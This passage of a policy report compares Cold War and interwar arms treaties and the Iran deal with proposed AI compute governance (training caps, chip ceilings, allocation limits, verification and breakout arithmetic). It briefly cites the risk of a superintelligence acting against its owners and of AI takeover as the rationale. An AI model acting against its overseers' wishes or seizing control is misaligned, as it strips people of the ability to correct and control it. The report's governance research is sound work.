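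Counting launchers left a large gap because engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile. An American silo could hold three warheads and still count as one launcher. The United States and the Soviet Union each added thousands of warheads during the 1970s without exceeding the launcher limits. Later treaties counted more than launchers and required closer inspection.

| Agreement | Limit | Main verification | How it ended |
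|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet land-based launchers, with separate limits for submarines | Satellites and other intelligence | Expired in 1977, though both countries kept observing it |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Satellites and other intelligence | Never entered into force; both complied until 1986 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections, with monitors at factory gates | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of a violation |
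| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each | Inspections and data exchanges | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers in total, 1,550 deployed warheads each | Up to 18 inspections a year and data exchanges | Expired in February 2026 |

START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, much as H100-equivalents assign a speed to each type of chip. New START counted the warheads actually on the missiles. Inspectors picked a missile at a base, the crew removed its nose cone, and the inspectors counted the objects underneath while covers hid their design.

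Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah, until the inspections ended in 2001. The missile that the United States later cited as a Russian violation came after that, so inspections probably need to continue for as long as factories can make the forbidden item.

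Inspections under New START stopped well before the treaty's limits ended. The newspaper The Republic reports that they stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US government found no large-scale Russian violation afterwards, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

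New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) reports that Russia offered to observe the limits informally for another year, but Washington never formally replied. Russia then said it would stay within them as long as the United States did. The Trump administration wants a new treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and addresses China's growing arsenal, but China has refused to join such talks while its arsenal is so much smaller. In November the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits.

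New START capped deployed warheads but let the United States and Russia keep others in storage, so both could now expand their deployed arsenals quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and realistically 400 to 500 to its submarines. Another 800 are available for bombers, and crews could load hundreds of those within days or weeks. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. These stored warheads resemble a compute overhang. The negotiators partly foresaw the problem and capped undeployed launchers to make a sudden expansion harder. A ceiling on chips would likewise have to include those in warehouses.

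### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could easily afford. Together with France and Italy, they agreed in Washington in 1922 to limit both the total tonnage of their fleets and the size of each ship.

| Type of ship | Total tonnage | Limit per ship |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns |
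| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, 60,000 each for France and Italy | 27,000 tons, with some exceptions |
| Cruisers | No limit | 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns |

Cruisers at first had a size limit per ship but no limit on total tonnage. The major navies soon began building cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and competed over how many they had. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit total cruiser tonnage as well. A per-run training cap with no limit on chips would have the same gap. Developers would probably train many models just below the cap, and unlike cruisers, those models could be merged into one.

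The treaty had no inspectors, and some navies reported false tonnages. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, well below their true weight. It also built them so that it could replace their 6-inch guns with 8-inch ones, which it did from 1939. Italy's cruiser Gorizia was clearly over the limit when it entered a British dock at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

The treaty ended because Japan withdrew, not because of evasion. Japan had accepted a tonnage limit three-fifths the size of America's or Britain's, and many of its naval officers resented the ratio. It gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the battleship Yamato, which took four years to complete and, at about 64,000 tons, was nearly twice the old limit for a single battleship.

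Tonnage is a more stable measure than FLOP, but ships of similar tonnage still improved. The American battleship Colorado, completed in 1923, had eight 16-inch guns and a speed of 21 knots. North Carolina, completed in 1941, had nine and could reach 28 knots, with about a tenth more tonnage. That is a modest gain for 18 years. If AI training becomes three times as efficient each year, a fixed number of FLOP achieves nine times as much after two years.

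### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges before the 2015 deal, roughly 10,000 of them running. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear explosion. Power reactors usually need 3–5%, and weapons about 90%. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium to at most 3.67%, using 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge, and to keep up to 300 kg of the enriched gas. The aim was to lengthen breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

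A rough calculation shows why the deal needed limits on both the machines and the uranium:

breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly work of each)

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. A state that starts with natural uranium needs about 5,400 units to make enough material for one bomb. A permitted stock of 300 kg of enriched uranium reduces this to about 4,400, because some of the work is already done. A large stock enriched to 3.67% reduces it to about 1,500. An old Iranian centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year.

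| Limits in force | Work still needed | Centrifuges | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 units | 10,000 | 2 months |
| Centrifuges only | 1,500 units | 5,060 | 4 months |
| Uranium stock only | 4,400 units | 10,000 | 6 months |
| Both | 4,400 units | 5,060 | 12 months |

The calculation omits the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges but matches the official estimates well. It also shows why the enrichment level mattered. If the same 300 kg were at 20%, only about 340 units of work would remain, and breakout would take four weeks.

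The deal also restricted the testing of newer centrifuges. If each permitted machine had done five times as much work, breakout time would have fallen from a year to a little over two months. To guard against secret plants, inspectors could monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mines and mills for 25.

Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal's main limits, but the United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. It had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to that level by June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) describes Washington and Tehran as being in "a frozen war of rival blockades" by November 2026. The deal's limits worked while they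 were in force, but they could not keep the parties in the deal.

### What carries over to AI

The cases support controlling chips at the factory. Frontier chips resemble missiles and centrifuges in that nobody can make them in a small workshop, and rival states have already accepted foreign monitors at sensitive plants. New START's covered warheads are also a precedent for inspections that verify one fact without exposing other secrets. Lamberth and Scharre cite research that identifies the risk of such exposure as a central obstacle to arms control, because the openness needed to verify an agreement can also reveal weaknesses to a rival.

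Limits can also last for some years without formal legal force. Both superpowers observed the 150-kiloton limit from the 1970s, long before it took effect, and the SALT II limits were also observed for a time, although the treaty never took effect. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status seems to have little effect on its success. They also find that agreements are easier when fewer countries have to take part. The 1996 test ban gave each of 44 countries the power to delay its entry into force. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty avoids this by starting with the United States and China and adding others later.

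The argument for combining limits rests on more than analogy. The Washington treaty set a total limit on battleships but not on cruisers, and the same navies then competed in cruisers. Calculations for the Iran deal show how much each limit added. Neither case proves that a combined AI treaty would work, but both suggest that limiting one quantity encourages states to expand another.

### Where the comparison fails

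A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so the test-ban network can monitor a country without its permission. A training run sends out no comparable signal to distinguish it from inference. Test bans therefore offer little evidence that governments could verify a training cap from a distance.

If inspectors missed 0.1% of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each country, they would miss one or two, which would hardly affect the balance between two large arsenals. The same share of the world's AI chips is about 20,000, enough to exceed a training-run cap of 10^24 FLOP within two days.

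**Civilian uses.** Warheads have no civilian use, so cutting their number doesn't deprive the public of any service. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and point out that private companies do most of its development. Centrifuges are a closer match for chips because they also make reactor fuel. But Iran's centrifuges all enriched uranium, and inspectors could measure the enrichment level by testing a sample. A data centre runs thousands of different programs, and no comparable test shows whether one of them is forbidden.

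**Stored progress.** A state that already holds enriched uranium has less work left to do if it decides to violate a treaty, and the same is true of a state with a partly trained model. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, for example, a state could legally complete a fifth of a training run the size of Grok 4's before exceeding the cap. Iran gave up about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in 2015 by shipping it to Russia, but a state that sent a model abroad could secretly keep a perfect copy.

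Japan needed four years to build the battleship Yamato, long enough for other navies to respond with ships of their own. The Iran deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Under a training cap alone, a state with as many chips as China has now could break out in about seven weeks, which is less warning than any of these treaties had to work with.

Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Nearly all countries have renounced chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, although nuclear weapons are far more destructive. Leaders who expect advanced AI to give them a decisive advantage would be reluctant to limit it. They might still do so if they feared the technology itself. None of these treaties is a good test of that, because the main argument for limiting AI is that a superintelligence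 might act against its owner's wishes, which a nuclear weapon does not do.

The United States and China also start from more unequal positions than the parties to those treaties did. American and Soviet forces were roughly comparable when SALT began, while Japan rejected a five-to-three naval ratio within 15 years of accepting it. A freeze on AI chips at current levels would fix a ratio of about seven to one between the United States and China. A training cap would set the same limit for both countries, which might make it easier for China to accept.

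## Designs that combine chip limits with training caps

The 1922 naval treaty and the Iran deal each limited two quantities at once, and most of the detailed proposals for an AI agreement do the same. They differ on which limit should be the main constraint, and their figures for the largest legal training run differ by a factor of a thousand. No government has adopted any of these designs, so the case for them rests on argument, calculation and, for Plan A, a fictional scenario.

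### From one cap to paired limits

*Taking control* (2023) recommended a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP on training, which it estimated to be about the size of ChatGPT. A multinational institution would enforce the cap and study how to control powerful AI. Companies training somewhat smaller models would have to show evidence that the models were safe.

A draft treaty with the same cap adds a lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, above which developers would have to follow safety rules. One H100 performs that many operations in about a month, so the rules would apply to individual researchers. States would have to report where they keep large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the treaty would not limit how much they own. They would review the cap at least once a year, and any state could leave on six months' notice.

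This is close to a pure training cap and, like one, has a short breakout time. The notice period helps only if a state announces its departure and then waits. The draft also bans possessing or using models above the cap. Scher and colleagues report that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so a strict reading of the ban would take most leading chatbots out of service.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes banning training above 10^27 FLOP and also banning any AI system from running at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. The training cap is twice the size of the Grok 4 run, so it would not have stopped any run on record in mid-2026. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at full speed would run at the speed limit and reach the training cap in just under four months. Developers would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s,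 or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote custodian to keep computing.

The speed limit covers inference, which a training cap ignores. Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed an output, so agents that read one another's work would apparently count as a single system, while a million agents working separately would not. By the same rule, a distilled model's training compute includes its teacher's, which the European Commission's method leaves out. The rule is thorough, but an inspector would have to trace which outputs fed into which, and that is much harder than reading a total.

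### MIRI's draft agreement and Plan S

The draft by Scher and colleagues caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Developers would submit their code and data before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. A third threshold, 10^23 FLOP, applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of those models have public weights, so governments could not stop people from using them but could prevent large upgrades.

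The draft counts operations as the number performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A 32-bit operation therefore counts as two, and developers gain nothing by switching to longer number formats.

Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored site. The limit covers memory as well as speed. About 14 of Nvidia's H20s would exceed it on memory alone, though together they are only about as fast as two H100s. The memory limit partly makes up for the way H100-equivalents undercount inference chips. Owners could keep large data centres where they are, but might have to move smaller clusters into monitored buildings and use them remotely.

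The draft sets no ceiling on the total number of chips, but its governing council may limit yearly production to the replacement of old chips and modest growth, so that no country builds up the means for a fast breakout. The draft relies mainly on the training cap, with the limit on hardware stock available if needed. People could keep using existing models, and the joint technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

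The limit of 16 chips was chosen to fit a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about two years under favourable assumptions. One reader objected that the limit is far too strict, because matching today's largest runs on 16 chips would take nearly 2,000 years, but those runs far exceed the cap.

The AI Futures Project calls a long global halt Plan S, and Dean and Larsen point to MIRI's agreement as the version to implement. Supporters hope it would gain 25 years or more. The main objection is that the halt would eventually collapse and the race would resume. The AI Futures Project still considers Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than its own.

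### Plan A and Plan A*

In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A relies on a ceiling on capabilities that the two governments raise in steps, rather than a fixed FLOP cap or a ceiling on the world's chips. Companies publish their research, which lets dozens of them catch up with the leaders.

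Plan A favours bigger training runs over better algorithms because a covert project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, it would allow only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody stores their conversations, while up to 100 billion could run without that guarantee.

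Plan A* keeps many of these measures but relies mainly on scarce compute to slow research. A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2040, agrees that a version based on limiting compute would be easier to enforce. It would also leave less idle hardware for a sudden breakout.

Nobody has published numbers for Plan A*, but the research model that Whitfill and colleagues use allows a rough test of the estimate. Under the same assumptions that made a tenfold efficiency gain take eight years, and with compute fixed, efficiency would rise about 17-fold in 15 years and 34-fold in 30. The estimate is therefore plausible only if superintelligence on the permitted chips would need gains of about that size. The same gains could come sooner if AI systems took over much of the research.

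### Limits on how companies divide their compute

A third kind of limit, the compute allocation limit, restricts the share of a developer's compute that may go to a given activity. The developer can own any number of chips and train a model of any size within that share.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, described four options for American regulation:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies could be made to spend all their compute on serving customers.
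- **Minimum shares.** At least 70% of compute, for example, would serve customers and 25% would go to safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so auditors would not have to judge whether each project was really about safety.
- **Older models for research.** A company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's later proposal for a wait of 60 to 90 days is similar but much shorter.
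- **A cap on risk.** Independent assessors would check that a company caused less than, say, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe each month.

They would start with the pause and move towards the cap on risk, adopting either minimum shares or the rule on older models along the way. They consider the cap on risk ideal but hard to carry out well. Their example cap of 1% a month is also less strict than it sounds, because it allows a risk of more than 11% over a year.

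In November, Dean and Larsen developed the idea of minimum shares into an accounting system. A company would log every job on its chips, and software and staff would sort them into those that advance AI capabilities and those that don't. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check the figures. In their example, work on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%.

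Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think that delay would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to set up Plan A or Plan S. They published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Suppose a company uses half its compute for capabilities work and has to cut that share to 15%, a 3.3-fold reduction. If its total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, the permitted amount returns to the old level after about 15 months. It then keeps growing, always 15 months behind where it would have been. If the company starts at 66% instead, the lag is 19 months. The delay to capabilities could well be shorter, because researchers would use scarce chips more carefully.

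An allocation limit therefore delays growth only once. To keep slowing it, governments would have to lower the permitted share repeatedly or stop the company's total compute from growing, as a ceiling on chips does. The limit also does not prevent giant training runs. With 15% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, a developer could match the Grok 4 run in about two months.

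Measurement is another weakness. Dean and Larsen say their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or 1.4 times its allowance. They worry most about companies using unreported outside compute or classing capabilities research as something else.

| Design | Limit on training | Limit on chips | Who checks | What stays legal |
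|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Taking control* | 10^24 FLOP | None | A multinational institution | Smaller models, with evidence of safety above a lower threshold |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s for one running system | National agencies, then an international one | Smaller runs, registered above 10^25 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for upgrades of older models | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, with optional production limits | The United States and China separately, plus a joint technical body | Existing models, and approved runs above 10^22 FLOP |
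| Plan A | A ceiling on capability that rises over time | No ceiling, but nearly all chips in sites open to inspection | The United States and China inspect each other | Wide use of AI and gradual progress |
| Plan A* | No published number | Heavy limits on supply | Probably as in Plan A | Research on algorithms |
| Lifland and colleagues, minimum shares | None | None, but 95% of compute reserved for customers and published safety work | Auditors with access inside companies | Any work that fits in the remaining 5% |
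| Dean and Larsen | None | None, but at most 15% of compute for capabilities work | An independent auditor | Runs of any size within the share |

### What each layer adds when another fails

If a government seizes its declared chips and ignores a training cap, a ceiling on chips can still extend the time it needs to train a model above the cap from weeks to months. Limits on chip production also mean that less computing power will have built up for larger training runs if the agreement collapses altogether.

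Training caps also support chip limits, which allow any use of the permitted chips. Without a cap, a country with a large quota could legally train a dangerous model. An allocation limit, in turn, restricts the many smaller experiments that a cap allows. Barnett considers another form of cap, a budget for all the operations an actor may use in a given period. This would stop a developer from training ten models just below a per-run cap and merging them. A budget of 10^26 FLOP a year is about what 8,000 H100s can perform, so it works much like a hardware limit.

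Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their combined design to a tripod that is liable to collapse if it loses a leg. The legs are FLOP caps built into chips, tracking of chips and their users, and legal controls such as production quotas. The comparison fits, but the parts depend on each other more than it suggests. A cap built into new chips does not limit old ones, and a production quota does little if some factories go untracked.

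Several layers of restrictions can fail together because inspectors can apply them only to chips they know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on AI research has this weakness, including rules that never mention compute. For example, a company required to wait before using a new model internally could use it immediately on unmonitored chips.

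A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let h be the chance that a violator has enough undeclared chips for its project, and suppose that it uses them if it can. If each of n independent checks on declared chips misses a violation with probability m, the chance of missing the project is

h + (1 − h) × m^n

With h at 10%, m at 20% and three checks, the chance is 10.7%. Adding a fourth check lowers it only to 10.1%, while halving h lowers it to 5.8%. These inputs are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the checks on declared chips are already good. In that case, money is better spent on finding undeclared chips than on monitoring declared ones more closely.

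The shared chip count is also uncertain, as the wide range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate shows. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before a deal. An error as large as that 14-fold range would weaken the training cap, the allocation limit and the ceiling on chips at once.

Whistleblowers, intelligence work and records of memory production are therefore especially valuable, because they don't depend on what chip owners declare.

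### A worked design

Suppose governments choose a cap of 10^25 FLOP and want any covert violation to take at least a year, so that they have time to find it and respond. The number of unmonitored chips they can tolerate in one violator's hands is

unmonitored chips = run cap ÷ (FLOP per chip per day × days)

At the speed and utilisation used throughout this report, the answer is about 790 H100-equivalents. A violator using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation would work 2.5 times as fast, so a careful government would plan for 320.

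When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the cap has to fall to 5 × 10^24 to prevent training of the same model, and the tolerable number of unmonitored chips falls to 160. If governments lowered only the cap, the violator could finish the training run in six months. The table shows further halvings and when each would come at two rates of algorithmic progress.

| Efficiency since the start | Run cap (FLOP) | Tolerable unmonitored chips (H100-equivalents) | Reached at 3× a year | Reached at 10× a year |
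|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10^25 | 320 | At the start | At the start |
| 2× | 5 × 10^24 | 160 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 4× | 2.5 × 10^24 | 80 | 15 months | 7 months |
| 8× | 1.25 × 10^24 | 40 | 23 months | 11 months |
| 20× | 5 × 10^23 | 16 | 33 months | 16 months |

These are totals across all of a violator's sites. If anyone may keep 16 chips at a site unmonitored, 20 such sites hold 320. Pooling them over ordinary connections might slow training tenfold, and the violator would then need about 200 sites to finish within a year. A limit on each site is therefore enough only while pooling stays slow or sales records show who owns the small clusters.

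Inspectors are far from these numbers today. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents. By the same formula, such a site would need a year to break a cap of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or six times the Grok 4 run. A site with 10,000 hidden chips would need a year to break a cap of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat below Grok 4. A lower cap would still limit developers that obey it and those that use monitored chips, but a government with a large hidden site could break it in less than a year.

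Governments could therefore start with a cap near today's frontier and lower it as they find more chips. To keep the one-year margin while efficiency triples annually, they would have to cut the number of hidden chips by two-thirds every year. That might be possible early on but would become much harder once only deliberately hidden chips were left.

### Which limit could start first

Allocation limits could probably start soonest, because one government can impose them on companies under its own law. Lifland and colleagues say the US government could require companies to slow down today with little setup. They add that this would also slow China, because its companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer algorithms to steal. Scher and colleagues expect less from the US acting alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American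 pause. If the two countries made an agreement but nobody enforced it elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up after a couple of years.

Chip tracking could follow quickly. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries would list and consolidate their larger clusters within 120 days and update the list every 90 days. One option is to declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This order starts with the sites inspectors can find, but it also gives a cheater more time to hide smaller ones.

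Writers disagree about the timing of a training cap. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, writes as a non-expert that a pause today would probably require shutting down data centres, and that better verification tools would let them reopen. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could begin now by working inside laboratories and data centres, questioning staff and checking equipment. It compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing.

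The two views are compatible if the host country allows that much access. An American inspector could probably work this way in an American company, but a Chinese inspector asking to read the same company's code would meet far more resistance. Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot adequately verify. A cap could then start almost at once, but people would lose AI services until the tools improved. The draft projects that secure monitoring built into chips will take another two to five years.

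Governments should start monitoring chip factories early, even if they limit production later. Each month of unmonitored production adds chips that inspectors may never find, but a government that already knows what the factories make can impose a production limit at any time.

### Who decides when governments disagree

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* uses an episode from the AI Futures Project's scenario to illustrate its complaint about missing decision procedures. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other by phone until Xi accepts a ban in both countries.

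The critic argues that agreements normally narrow what countries have to fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. Without such rules, every new training method could cause a crisis in which countries threaten destruction. The threat would also be harder to judge than a nuclear one, because radar can show that missiles are in the air, while the evidence of dangerous AI development might be the conflicting opinions of a panel of experts.

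One of the plan's authors replied in the same discussion that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author also argued that published research and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even without formal procedures. That is a reasonable defence if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but it does less to explain why either government would sign. Each would place a large part of its economy within its rival's reach before knowing how they would settle disputes.

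Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, which could act only by consensus. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could lower the training cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

These rules protect each country from the other, but they also leave the cap unchanged when the two disagree. As algorithms improve, the same cap permits more capable models, so a deadlock favours whichever government wants looser limits. The draft could instead lower the cap on a schedule unless both governments voted to hold it. Either government could then force tighter limits on both countries by withholding its vote.
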